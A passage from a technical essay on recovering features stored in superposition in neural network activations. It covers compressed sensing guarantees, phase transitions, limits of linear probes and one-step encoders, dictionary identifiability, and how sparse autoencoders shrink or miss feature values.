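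Coherence is easy to compute but gives weak guarantees. By the Welch bound, μ is at least about 1/√m when n is much larger than m, so coherence can't guarantee recovery for more than about √m/2 active features. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 32. If the directions are random, the largest overlap among the roughly 500 billion pairs is likely to be around 0.11, which guarantees recovery for only about five active features. The guarantees are weak because the proof assumes that all the relevant overlaps are as large as the largest one and that their effects add up. In a random dictionary, most overlaps are much smaller and their effects partly cancel.

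### Restricted isometry and the compressed sensing rate

A better guarantee comes from looking at groups of columns together. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, use the restricted isometry constant δₛ. It is the smallest number for which every s-sparse vector z satisfies

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If δₛ is small, every group of s columns behaves almost like a set of perpendicular unit vectors. When s is 2k and δₛ is below 1, any 2k columns must be independent, so the uniqueness theorem applies. The constant also gives a margin of safety, since different k-sparse vectors then have activations that are at least √(1 − δ₂ₖ) times as far apart as the vectors themselves.

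Candes and colleagues prove that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2. A dictionary of suitable random directions satisfies this with high probability when the width is at least of the order

m = O(k log(n/k))

The feature directions can have random Gaussian entries, or they can be the coin-flip directions from the argument about nearly orthogonal vectors. Candes, Romberg and Tao, and Donoho in *Compressed Sensing* (2006), established this way of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. The required width, a constant times k log(n/k), is almost proportional to the number of active features, k, and depends only logarithmically on the total number of features, n. Up to a constant, k log(n/k) is also the number of bits needed to specify which k of the n features are active.

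In a layer with n = 1,000,000 features, m = 4,096 dimensions and k = 100 active features per token, the average feature is active on one token in 10,000. Here k ln(n/k) is about 920, less than a quarter of the number of dimensions. Coherence can guarantee recovery for at most 32 active features in this layer, even with the best possible directions.

The figure of 920 leaves out a constant factor, so it isn't the required number of dimensions. If the constant for a given guarantee were 5, the layer would need 4,600 dimensions, more than it has. The calculation shows only that 100 is a plausible number of active features for such a layer.

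It also assumes a random dictionary, and training might not produce one. A single pair of similar directions can break the guarantee. If two unit directions have a positive inner product c, their difference has squared length 2 − 2c, instead of the 2 for perpendicular directions, so δₛ is at least c for every s of 2 or more. The condition δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2 therefore fails if any two directions have an inner product of 0.5 or more, even on inputs where neither feature is active. If a language model gives related features similar directions, as the small networks of Prieto and colleagues did, this guarantee may not apply to it.

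Checking a trained dictionary directly is also difficult. Coherence can be computed by comparing pairs of columns, but for k = 100 the obvious way to compute δ₄ₖ is to examine every set of 400 columns. In 2009, Cohen and colleagues noted that all known constructions with good enough constants relied on randomness.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use compressed sensing as one step in a general account of how to extract interpretable features from neural networks. They first argue that training makes the map from features to activations linear and invertible. When there are more features than dimensions, a linear map can be invertible only on a restricted set of inputs, such as sparse vectors. Their account therefore requires both sparse features and a dictionary with the properties above.

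### The transition from success to failure

Basis pursuit usually succeeds well beyond the range these guarantees cover. *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) cites work by Tanner and co-authors showing that the region of success is much larger than restricted isometry bounds suggest. In experiments with random dictionaries, the success rate stays close to one as the number of active features rises, then drops to almost zero around a critical value. The drop becomes sharper as the problem grows. *Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes* (2014) explains this sharpening by showing that the range of widths over which success turns into failure becomes negligible compared with the critical width.

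*Living on the edge* (2013) proves where the transition occurs for dictionaries with independent Gaussian entries. For basis pursuit, the critical width is approximately the minimum, over all t ≥ 0, of

k(1 + t²) + (n − k) · E[ReLU(|g| − t)²]

where g is a standard normal random number and E is the average. Here is what the formula gives for a million features:

| Active features (k) | Critical width (m) |
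|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,310 |
| 370 | about 4,100 |
| 1,000 | about 9,500 |

With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, recovery would almost always succeed. If each feature were active on one token in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, about 1,000 would be active at once and recovery would almost always fail. Requiring feature values to be non-negative raises the number of active features that can be recovered only a little, from about 370 to about 420.

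The same transition appears for other kinds of random dictionary. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009) proposed, based on experiments, that its location is the same for many of them, and *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) proved this for a large class. There are exceptions, such as a matrix whose entries are all 1. These results don't establish where recovery would fail for a trained dictionary, since its directions are neither independent nor random.

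A failure may also be hard to notice, because beyond the transition basis pursuit still returns a vector that reproduces h exactly, but with the wrong features. Researchers who measured only reconstruction error would not detect the failure.

### Every sparse input or most sparse inputs

The restricted isometry result guarantees recovery for every k-sparse vector. For any fixed feature vector, the transition formula gives the width at which recovery succeeds for most random dictionaries. A typical random dictionary therefore works for most feature vectors but may fail for some.

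Recovering every sparse vector can be much harder than recovering most of them. Suppose two of a million features have exactly the same direction. When just one of the two is active, no method can tell which it is, so no method can recover every vector, even among those with a single active feature. But if 100 features are active at random, the chance that either of the two is active is about 0.02 percent. On all other inputs, the duplicate directions need not prevent recovery.

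There is the same gap for uniqueness. With Gaussian directions in 4,096 dimensions, if a vector has up to 2,048 active features, no other vector with as few active features produces the same activation. This holds for up to 4,095 active features if we ignore a set of feature values that has probability zero.

Cohen and colleagues found an even larger gap for vectors that are only approximately sparse. They required the Euclidean recovery error to stay within a constant factor of the error from keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Meeting this standard for every vector requires a width of order n, which rules out any substantial compression, while a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to meet it with high probability for each vector separately.

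A guarantee that recovery works for most inputs may be enough for interpreting a language model, but only if it covers most real text. The usual results assume that the active features are chosen at random. In real text, related features tend to occur together, and their directions may also be similar, so combinations that are hard to recover could be much more common than random sampling suggests. A safety researcher looking for a rare combination would also need recovery to work on that combination, not just on average.

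### Noise and unexplained parts of the activation

Real activations have a remainder e, so requiring Wz = h would force basis pursuit to explain noise with features. The standard solution is to allow a small mismatch:

minimise |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ| subject to ‖Wz − h‖ ≤ ε

where ε is an upper limit on the length of e. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, show that sparse recovery can be stable for suitable dictionaries, although it is unstable in general. Candes and colleagues report that the coherence version of this result allows at most (1 + 1/μ)/4 active features, half the limit without noise. In the 4,096-dimensional example, that is at most 16.

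Under their restricted isometry condition, Candes and colleagues prove that

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ Cε

where ẑ is the recovered vector. The constant C is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 1/5 and about 10.5 when it is 1/4. The error is therefore at most proportional to the noise, even though W has a huge null space.

These constants matter when the remainder e is large. Suppose 100 features are active with value 1, so that z has length 10 and Wz has length close to 10. If e has 10 percent of the squared length of Wz, its length is about 3.2 and the bound on the error is about 28, which is larger than the error of 10 from guessing that every feature is zero. The bound guarantees an error of at most 1 only if e has no more than about 0.013 percent of the squared length of Wz.

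The typical error could be far smaller than this worst case. Candes and colleagues compare their method with one that is given the active features and only estimates their values. If the remainder e pointed in a random direction, that second method would have an error of about 0.5 in this example, because only about 100/4,096 of e's squared length would lie along the active directions. But the remainder of a language model's activation may not be random. It could contain features missing from the dictionary, or curved representations that the dictionary describes badly, and these could look like combinations of known features.

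Candes and colleagues also cover vectors with many small entries instead of exact zeros. The error bound then has an extra term equal to the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries, divided by √k and multiplied by a constant (about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 1/5). For this term to stay below 1 in the example, the other 999,900 features must average about one millionth or less in absolute value. A feature vector described as "mostly zero" because most of its values look small might not meet this condition.

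### Recovery through correlation

Even without sparsity, a linear map can recover the features if their values vary in only r independent ways, with r no larger than m. In that case z = Bs, where s is a list of r numbers and B is a fixed n × r matrix, so the activation is h = WBs. If the columns of WB are linearly independent, a linear map recovers s from h, and multiplying s by B gives z.

The three directions at 120 degrees give a simple example. Suppose the third feature always equals the sum of the first two, so that z = (a, b, a + b). The activation is then

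h = (a/2 − b, −a√3/2)

The second coordinate gives a, the first then gives b, and the sum gives the third feature. All three features can be active at once, and a linear readout recovers them exactly.

A sparse readout would get this wrong. The vector (1, 1, 2) satisfies the rule, but it produces the same activation as (0, 0, 1), and basis pursuit would return (0, 0, 1) because its entries have a smaller sum. That would be the better answer if the features were sparse and uncorrelated. Because both vectors produce the same activation, the choice of readout has to be based on knowledge of how the features behave.

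Prieto and colleagues found both linear and nonlinear recovery in their networks trained on word lists. For the twelve months, a linear readout explained 98 percent of the variance, although no two months had perpendicular directions. They also tested all 10,000 words in a network with 800 dimensions, counting a word as recovered if a readout explained at least half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words passed with a linear readout, while another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear one. Linear recovery therefore worked for only a small share of the vocabulary, even with real correlations between words.

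Both kinds of recovery can contribute to the same feature. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. The network reconstructed them poorly when each appeared alone, but its reconstructions explained more than half of their variance in ordinary text. In 81 percent of the samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU helped suppress false positives when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

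Recovery of this kind is partly a guess from context. It works well on typical text but can fail when a feature appears without the features that usually accompany it, as with "Beatles" on its own. The correlations must also hold on the inputs where the readout is used, so a readout fitted to encyclopaedia articles might make more mistakes on code or on deliberately unusual prompts.

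## What a linear or one-step readout can recover

If the feature directions are random, basis pursuit can recover 100 active features out of a million from 4,096 dimensions. It solves an optimisation problem for each activation, which no single transformer layer does. The attention heads and MLP neurons in the next layer first multiply the activation by fixed weights, and each neuron then adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. That layer may therefore be unable to read a feature that only an optimiser can recover.

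Researchers face a similar limit when they use a linear probe, a linear function trained to detect or measure one feature from activations. Below, a one-step readout means a linear map followed by an offset and a simple nonlinear function.

### Two features in one dimension

The earlier example from Shi and colleagues, with two opposite features, is small enough that we can compare readouts exactly. In that example, h = z₁ − z₂, and each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

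The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active, when it returns 0 for each instead of 1. This happens with probability p², which is therefore the mean squared error for each feature. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the fraction of variance explained is

1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.947 when p is 0.05, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear readout of z₁ from h explains a fraction of the variance of z₁ equal to their squared correlation. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is 1/2 for every p. This readout estimates z₁ as p + h/2. When p is 0.05, the estimate is 0.55 if only the first feature is active, 0.05 if neither is, and −0.45 if only the second is. A larger weight on h would bring the 0.55 closer to 1 but would also move the −0.45 closer to −1.

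The ReLU readout explains more variance than the linear one whenever p is below 1/3. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, meaning that only a non-linear readout recovers the feature to within the chosen tolerance. In linear superposition, a linear readout is enough.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation h is a weighted sum of feature directions, h = Wz. Linear accessibility means each feature also has a fixed reading direction rᵢ whose inner product with h is within ε of the feature's true value zᵢ. They ask how wide a layer must be for both to hold on every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1.

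For a fixed error ε, a width of order k² log n is provably enough to read n features linearly when at most k are active, and a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. Recovering the features by optimisation needs a width of only order k log(n/k). If k is fixed, the number of linearly accessible features still grows exponentially with width. Linear readout is therefore compatible with superposition, but it works with far fewer active features than optimisation does at the same width.

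To prove the upper bound, Garg and colleagues use random unit directions and read each feature along its own direction. If any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, k active features add less than ε of interference. The earlier calculation for nearly orthogonal directions, with ε/k as the tolerance, shows that a width of 4k² ln n/ε² is enough.

For the lower bound, let R be the matrix whose rows are the reading directions. The entry of M = RW in row i and column j is the effect of feature j on the reading of feature i. M has rank at most m. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because the readout has to be right when a feature is active alone, and rescaling the rows makes them exactly 1. The proof then shows that a layer that is too narrow leads to a contradiction:

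1. According to a lemma by Alon, a square matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, some off-diagonal entry must therefore exceed ε/k in absolute value.
2. The lemma also applies to every group of n/(4k + 1) features. Each such group must contain a pair in which one feature affects the reading of the other by more than ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of linked points, shows that there must then be many such pairs. Some feature must receive interference above ε/k from at least 2k others.
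4. At least k of these 2k effects have the same sign. Activating those k features together produces an error greater than ε.

### A million features with 100 active

For n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, k² ln n is about 138,000. The lower-bound formula gives about 20,000, and the formula for optimisation gives about 920. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the last two figures to argue that a typical width of 4,096 is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery.

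All three figures leave out constants, which matter here. With ε = 0.5, the full upper bound is 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature, so the construction is useless at this size. In 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees linear access for only four active features. The lower bound holds only if ε exceeds k^1.5 · √5/√n, which is 2.24 for these values. Always guessing zero gives an error of at most 1, so the theorem does not show that 20,000 dimensions are necessary here. With ten active features, ε only has to exceed 0.07.

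A simpler argument shows that no linear readout can handle every input with 100 active features in this 4,096-dimensional layer. As we saw earlier, if a linear readout returns 1 for each feature when it is active alone with value 1, the total squared interference is at least n(n − m)/m. Some feature must therefore receive squared interference averaging at least 0.00024 from each of the others, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.0156. If we activate the 100 features with the largest effects on it and choose the sign of each value so that the effects add up, the false signal is at least 1.56, larger than the true signal of 1. If features can only be 0 or 1, we cannot choose the signs, but the interference can still reach about 1.1.

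### Adding a bias and an activation function

Garg and colleagues show that applying a nonlinear function to a linear readout, as neurons do, does not reduce the required width much in the worst case. They consider on-off features and require only that a linear score be above some threshold when the feature is active and not otherwise. The necessary width still grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(n/k).

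A neuron's bias shifts every linear score by the same amount, and an increasing activation function keeps the scores in order. If inputs with a feature always produce a higher output than inputs without it, they must also have higher linear scores. A neuron can therefore separate the two groups only if a threshold on a linear score could do so.

This is compatible with the two-feature example, where a ReLU raised the explained variance from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. The example measures average error on random inputs, while the theorem requires success on every input, including the rare ones where both features are active and the ReLU fails.

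In that example, the ReLU also corrects the size of the reading without improving the separation, an effect the theorem does not cover. On inputs with at most one active feature, the linear score already has the right order, since h is 1 when the first feature is active and 0 or −1 otherwise. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0. This halves the width needed for accurate values on those inputs, but a constant factor does not affect how the necessary width grows with k.

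### Reading most inputs instead of every input

A linear readout that fails on one combination of features in a billion may still be useful. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, finds that if the readout only has to work with high probability, the layer's width must be of order k log n, nearly the same as for recovery by optimisation.

The improvement comes from cancellation. In the worst case, k interference terms of size 1/√m all have the same sign and add up to k/√m. If the directions are random, their signs vary and the total is typically about √(k/m). Vompa proves that, without noise, all n readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

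m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The table compares the growth rates, again without constants.

| Readout and inputs | Order of width | n = 1,000,000, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, every sparse input | k log(n/k) | 920 |
| Linear, one set of active features with high probability | k log n | 1,380 |
| Linear, every sparse input, lower bound | (k²/log k) log(n/k) | 20,000 |
| Linear, every sparse input, upper bound | k² log n | 138,000 |

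With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, so 4,096 would not be enough to guarantee that all million readings are accurate, though it could be enough for most of them. Suppose 100 features are active with value 1. The interference on each reading then has a standard deviation of about 0.16. If we count a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5, we will wrongly count about 690 inactive features. With a cut-off of 0.7, we will wrongly count only about four, and we will miss about three of the 100 active features. A one-step readout can therefore work well on average in a layer where it cannot work on every input. It would do worse if the active values varied, because a feature with a value of 0.4 would usually fall below the cut-off.

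The guarantee applies to a set of active features chosen independently of the random directions. Related features in a trained model may not meet this condition, so their interference may not cancel. Vompa says this interference can help with familiar combinations but may not help with unusual ones, such as Christmas in July. Vompa also calls the connection between the theorem and language models speculative.

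### Reading directions and writing directions

So far, most of the examples have read a feature along the direction in which it is written, wᵢ. The best reading direction can be different. Suppose two features have writing directions 60 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (1/2, √3/2)

Reading the first feature along w₁ picks up half of the second feature's value. Reading along r₁ = (1, −1/√3) removes this interference, because r₁ · w₁ = 1 and r₁ · w₂ = 0. The vector r₁ points 30 degrees away from w₁. It is also about 15 percent longer, so it amplifies random noise by about 15 percent.

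Linear access requires each feature's reading direction to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions, but the writing directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example. A slightly simplified version starts with nearly perpendicular unit directions cᵢ that work for both reading and writing, and adds two new dimensions with unit vectors a and b. Feature i is then written along cᵢ + 3a and read along cᵢ + 3b. Because a and b are perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, all the readings stay the same. But the cosine between any two writing directions is now about 0.9, and the cosine between each feature's reading and writing directions is only 0.1.

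The construction depends on long vectors. Garg and colleagues show that if all reading and writing vectors have lengths close to 1 and the allowed error is small, each feature's reading and writing directions must nearly coincide, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

This distinction matters when researchers intervene on a model, because adding the direction a probe uses to read a feature may be a poor way to increase that feature's value. In the 60-degree example, adding r₁ to the activation increases z₁ by 4/3 and decreases z₂ by 2/3, whereas adding w₁ changes only z₁. Sparse autoencoders likewise have separate weights for reading and writing each latent. Garg and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to ask whether the reading direction or the writing direction is the feature's true direction.

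### What a failed linear probe shows

A low score on a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent from an activation. In the two-feature example, a linear probe explains only half of the variance, even though a ReLU recovers nearly all of it. The choice of score also matters, because a classifier that thresholds the same h at 1/2 would detect the first feature correctly on every input except those where both features are active.

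If a probe fails despite having enough data and training to find the best linear function, no single neuron in the next layer that reads this activation can separate inputs with the feature from those without it more accurately than the probe did. Several neurons together might do better, as might several layers.

The limits on linear access apply to reading every feature at once, so a layer might still make some features much easier to read than others. Borobia and colleagues define a number for each feature that depends on how the other features' directions can combine to reproduce its direction. If this number is larger than the number of active features, a linear probe with an offset can detect the feature with some margin for error. This guarantee is stronger than knowing that some readout could identify the active features.

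A probe's success can also be misleading. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with three features in two dimensions, at most two of which are active at once. The probe is trained to detect whether the first feature's value is above 0.5. The training data contain the first and second features together, and the second and third together, but never the first and third. Because the first feature always appears with the second in training, a probe can score well by partly detecting the second. It then fails when the first appears with the third.

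In larger synthetic tests with up to 500 features, linear probes reached an accuracy of about 0.83 on new combinations. A sparse solver that knew the true dictionary reached about 0.97, even with 10,000 features, so the activations contained the information needed for the task. This evidence is limited to synthetic data, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

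### What one-step encoders lose

Sparse autoencoders usually estimate all feature values with a one-step readout, called an encoder. Klindt and colleagues describe this as amortised inference. Researchers train one fast function to approximate the solutions to an optimisation problem, instead of solving the problem separately for each activation. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy.

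*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap cannot be zero if a layer has more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. To see why for non-negative features, let M again give the effect of each feature on each reading before the ReLU. When feature i is active alone, its reading must equal zᵢ. When features i and j are both active, the reading of i must still equal zᵢ, so feature j can have no effect on it. This is true of every pair, so all the off-diagonal entries of M must be zero. Since its n diagonal entries are non-zero, M has rank n, but its rank cannot exceed m, which is less than n. Adding a bias does not avoid the contradiction.

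The theorem concerns exact recovery on every sparse input, so it does not rule out a readout that makes small errors or succeeds on most inputs. It also does not apply when only one feature can be active at a time. In that case, a ReLU readout of the three directions at 120 degrees is exact.

Iterative solvers avoid the limit by using their own earlier estimates. One common family repeats the update

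ẑ ← T( ẑ + ηWᵀ(h − Wẑ) )

where ẑ is the current estimate, η is a step size and T shrinks values towards zero and sets small ones to exactly zero. If ẑ starts at zero, the first update is T(ηWᵀh), which is a one-step readout. Each later update first subtracts Wẑ, the part of the activation that the current estimate already explains. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, the interference initially has a standard deviation of about 0.16. Once the solver has found 90 of the features and their correct values, only the other ten still interfere, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.05. Weak features that were hidden at first can then become detectable.

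O'Neill and colleagues compared one-step encoders with more complex methods on synthetic data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features. They first trained encoders directly on the true feature values. Estimates from an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units had a correlation with those values about 0.1 higher than a one-step encoder's estimates. They then gave each method the true dictionary, and the best results came from optimising the one-step encoder's estimates separately for each input. The advantage of encoders with a hidden layer was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

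More iterations do not always help on real activations. Vompa trained several encoders on Qwen3-4B, each limited to 32 active latents, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. The increase was 0.100 with a one-step encoder, 0.132 with 16 rounds of a method that updates all the features together, and 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to a few very large values in language model activations, which can be subtracted before the smaller ones are fitted. However, each encoder learned its own dictionary, so the differences may not come from the readouts alone.

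A language model has many layers, so it may not be limited to one-step readouts either. Vompa cites a proof by Renpu Liu and colleagues that transformers can carry out an iterative sparse-recovery algorithm. A model could therefore use features over several layers that a one-step encoder cannot recover from any single layer, but the extent to which language models do this is unknown.

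## When the feature directions must be learned from the activations

Every readout so far, from the pseudoinverse to basis pursuit, assumes a known dictionary W. For a language model, W is unknown, and researchers must infer both the feature directions and the feature values z from a sample of activations. Identification is the search for W, and recovery is the calculation of z once W is known. Klindt and colleagues point out that compressed sensing assumes a known projection, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Its theorems therefore become useful only after identification has succeeded, because even a perfect solver returns the wrong features if it has the wrong dictionary.

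### What the data leave open

Some ambiguity always remains. Doubling a feature's direction and halving its value leaves every activation unchanged, and so does listing the features in a different order. If D is a diagonal matrix that rescales the features and P is a matrix that reorders them, then

Wz = (W D⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P D z)

This ambiguity in scale and sign is harmless because each feature is still active on the same inputs and its direction still lies along the same line. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every direction length one, and the sign by requiring feature values to be non-negative.

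A more harmful ambiguity arises when features often occur together. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". Suppose the tree direction w₁ and the sidewalk direction w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has value 1 when active. Suppose also that of every 100 inputs with at least one of the features, 90 have both, 5 have only the tree and 5 have only the sidewalk. An alternative dictionary keeps w₁ and w₂ but adds a combined direction, c = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, which is active whenever both features are present.

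| | True dictionary | Rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active features | 1.9 | 1 |
| Average sum of absolute values | 1.9 | 1.37 |

A method that looks for the sparsest exact description will choose the rival description, whose "tree" direction is inactive on 90 of the 95 inputs that contain a tree. A researcher who used that direction to detect trees would miss most of them.

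The rival dictionary uses fewer active features only because the two values are always equal when both features are present. If the values were 1 and 0.5, it would need both c and w₁, the same number of active features as the true dictionary. The sum of their absolute values would still be smaller, 1.21 instead of 1.5. A method that penalises this sum, as basis pursuit does, can therefore select combined directions even when they don't reduce the number of active features.

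If the tree and the sidewalk always occurred together with equal values, c alone could replace both directions, and nothing in the data would show that there were two features.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Classical theorems rule out such rivals when the data contain enough different combinations of features. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that there is no remainder, that at most k features are active at once, and that any 2k columns of W are linearly independent, which is the condition for different k-sparse vectors to have different activations. They ask when a dictionary of n directions that rebuilds each activation from at most k of them must be the same as W, apart from order and scale.

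When k = 1 and the data include each feature on its own, every activation is a multiple of a single true direction. The rival must therefore contain a direction parallel to each of the n true ones. Because no two true directions are parallel, these are all n of the rival's directions.

When two features are active, the activation lies in the plane spanned by their directions. Inputs with features 1 and 2 give activations in the plane of w₁ and w₂, and inputs with features 1 and 3 give activations in the plane of w₁ and w₃. These planes meet only along w₁, so finding both planes identifies that direction. If feature 1 occurred only with feature 2, the data would determine their shared plane but not the direction of feature 1 within it. Hillar and Sommer generalize this argument to a proof for any k.

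Their theorem assumes k + 1 randomly drawn activations for every possible set of k active features. For ten features with two active at a time, there are 45 sets, so 135 activations are enough. For a million features with 100 active, the number is about 10⁴⁴⁴. Far fewer might be enough, but no text corpus could supply that many. The theorem also assumes that we know n, and it doesn't give a procedure for finding the dictionary.

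Identification has worked in practice with much less data. Hillar and Sommer describe experiments in which researchers compressed small patches of natural images to half their original size with a random matrix and then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed patches. The learned directions looked like noise. But correlating the learned feature values with the original patches revealed the same edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images, so the features had survived compression.

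### The atomic-features theorem

The classical results compare dictionaries of the same size. Peng and colleagues also allow rivals with a different number of directions or a different number of active features. They assume the following:

- Every activation is exactly Wz, where z is non-negative and has at most k active features.
- W satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry condition, so ‖Wv‖ is at least a fixed fraction of ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse vector v.
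- Every set of k features occurs together, with values varied enough that they do not all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

The tree and sidewalk example violates the last assumption, which Peng and colleagues call richness. Whenever both features are present, their values are equal, so the pairs of values lie on a line within the plane of possible pairs.

Under these assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that any other dictionary satisfying the same isometry condition needs at least k active features to rebuild some activation. If such a dictionary has the same n and k, it must be identical to W except for the order of its directions. If it has fewer than n directions, it needs at least 2k of them for some input.

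The doubling is clearest when k = 1. A dictionary of n − 1 directions cannot contain all n true ones, so at least one feature needs two directions even when it occurs alone. For larger k, the proof links each true direction to the directions in the rival dictionary needed to build it. If the rival dictionary always uses fewer than 2k directions per input, Hall's theorem implies that every true direction can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary has at least n directions. With a million features and 100 active, a dictionary with one direction fewer would need at least 200 directions for some input.

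However, that input might be extremely rare, and a dictionary that allows a little error could omit a rare feature. The theorem also doesn't rule out larger dictionaries with at least k active features, and a sparse autoencoder may have more latents than the model has features. Richness is also implausible for language. For example, if a model has one feature for dogs and another for animals, no text can activate the dog feature without the animal feature.

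Peng and colleagues address error with a second theorem, the recovery principle. It concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature but reconstruct activations almost as well as any dictionary of their size could. If such a dictionary has room for n features, it approximately recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the n most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more of the common features. The guarantee is weak, because if a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guaranteed number grows only as the square root of n, although dictionaries recovered many more features in simulations. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary is allowed the correct number of active features and that no feature nearly always accompanies another.

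A third theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a parent feature such as "animal" is active whenever its child "dog" is. Let the parent have direction w₁ and value z₁, and let the child have w₂ and z₂. For any λ ≥ 0,

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)w₁ + z₂(w₂ − λw₁)

Both sides have the same number of active features, and each feature is active on the same inputs. The data can therefore show when the dog feature is active without determining its direction. This is enough to detect the feature but not to steer with it, because adding w₂ − λw₁ would also reduce the animal feature.

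The theory leads to three predictions that researchers can test without knowing the true features. Many directions in a small sparse autoencoder should reappear in all larger ones. Autoencoders trained on different text should share the features common in both. Large enough autoencoders should contain both parents and children, including parents that disappeared at intermediate sizes. Peng and colleagues found support for all three in two text-embedding models, though they have not yet tested the residual stream.

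These tests could refute the theory more easily than confirm it. If two features always occur together, autoencoders of every size would find the same direction combining both, and they would find it again in every dataset where the two still occur together. A direction that keeps reappearing may therefore still be a mixture of features.

### The sparse autoencoder objective

Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary and a readout at the same time. A typical one with q latents processes an activation as follows:

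1. The encoder computes the latent values, a = ReLU(Eh + b). Here E is a q × m matrix and b is a list of offsets.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Da + c, where D is an m × q matrix and c is another offset.
3. The loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_q), where λ sets the strength of the penalty on latent values.
4. Gradient descent adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the average loss over many activations.

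Researchers treat the columns of D as estimates of the feature directions and a as an estimate of the feature values. They usually keep the columns at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking a and enlarging D. Some designs have no penalty, such as the TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the largest few latent values on each input and sets the others to zero.

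This loss does not include the true feature vector z. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat recovering the features and doing well on the training objective as separate outcomes. An autoencoder can achieve one without the other even when it has learned every direction correctly.

### Values that shrink or vanish

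The penalty shrinks the feature values. Suppose one feature with value z is active, and the autoencoder has learned its direction correctly. The loss is (z − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = z − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true value of 1 becomes 0.9, and any value below 0.1 becomes zero.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that values can also shrink without a penalty. The paper studies autoencoders that have no offsets and whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. If overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, one optimal solution has W as the decoder, which makes the latent values ReLU(WᵀWz).

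In one example, the first feature has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. The true values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature is the strongest, but it appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent. In another example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the true values are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0).

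Some of this loss comes from compression, not the autoencoder. In the opposite-pair example, the true values and the returned values produce the same activation. In the 120-degree example, the true values produce the same activation as (0.4, 0.2, 0), which a sparse solver limited to non-negative values would return. The autoencoder's one-step answer does not reproduce that activation.

The loss can miss such errors because it depends on ‖W(z − ẑ)‖², where ẑ is the estimated feature vector, and not on ‖z − ẑ‖². In the opposite-pair example, the first is zero and the second is 1.28.

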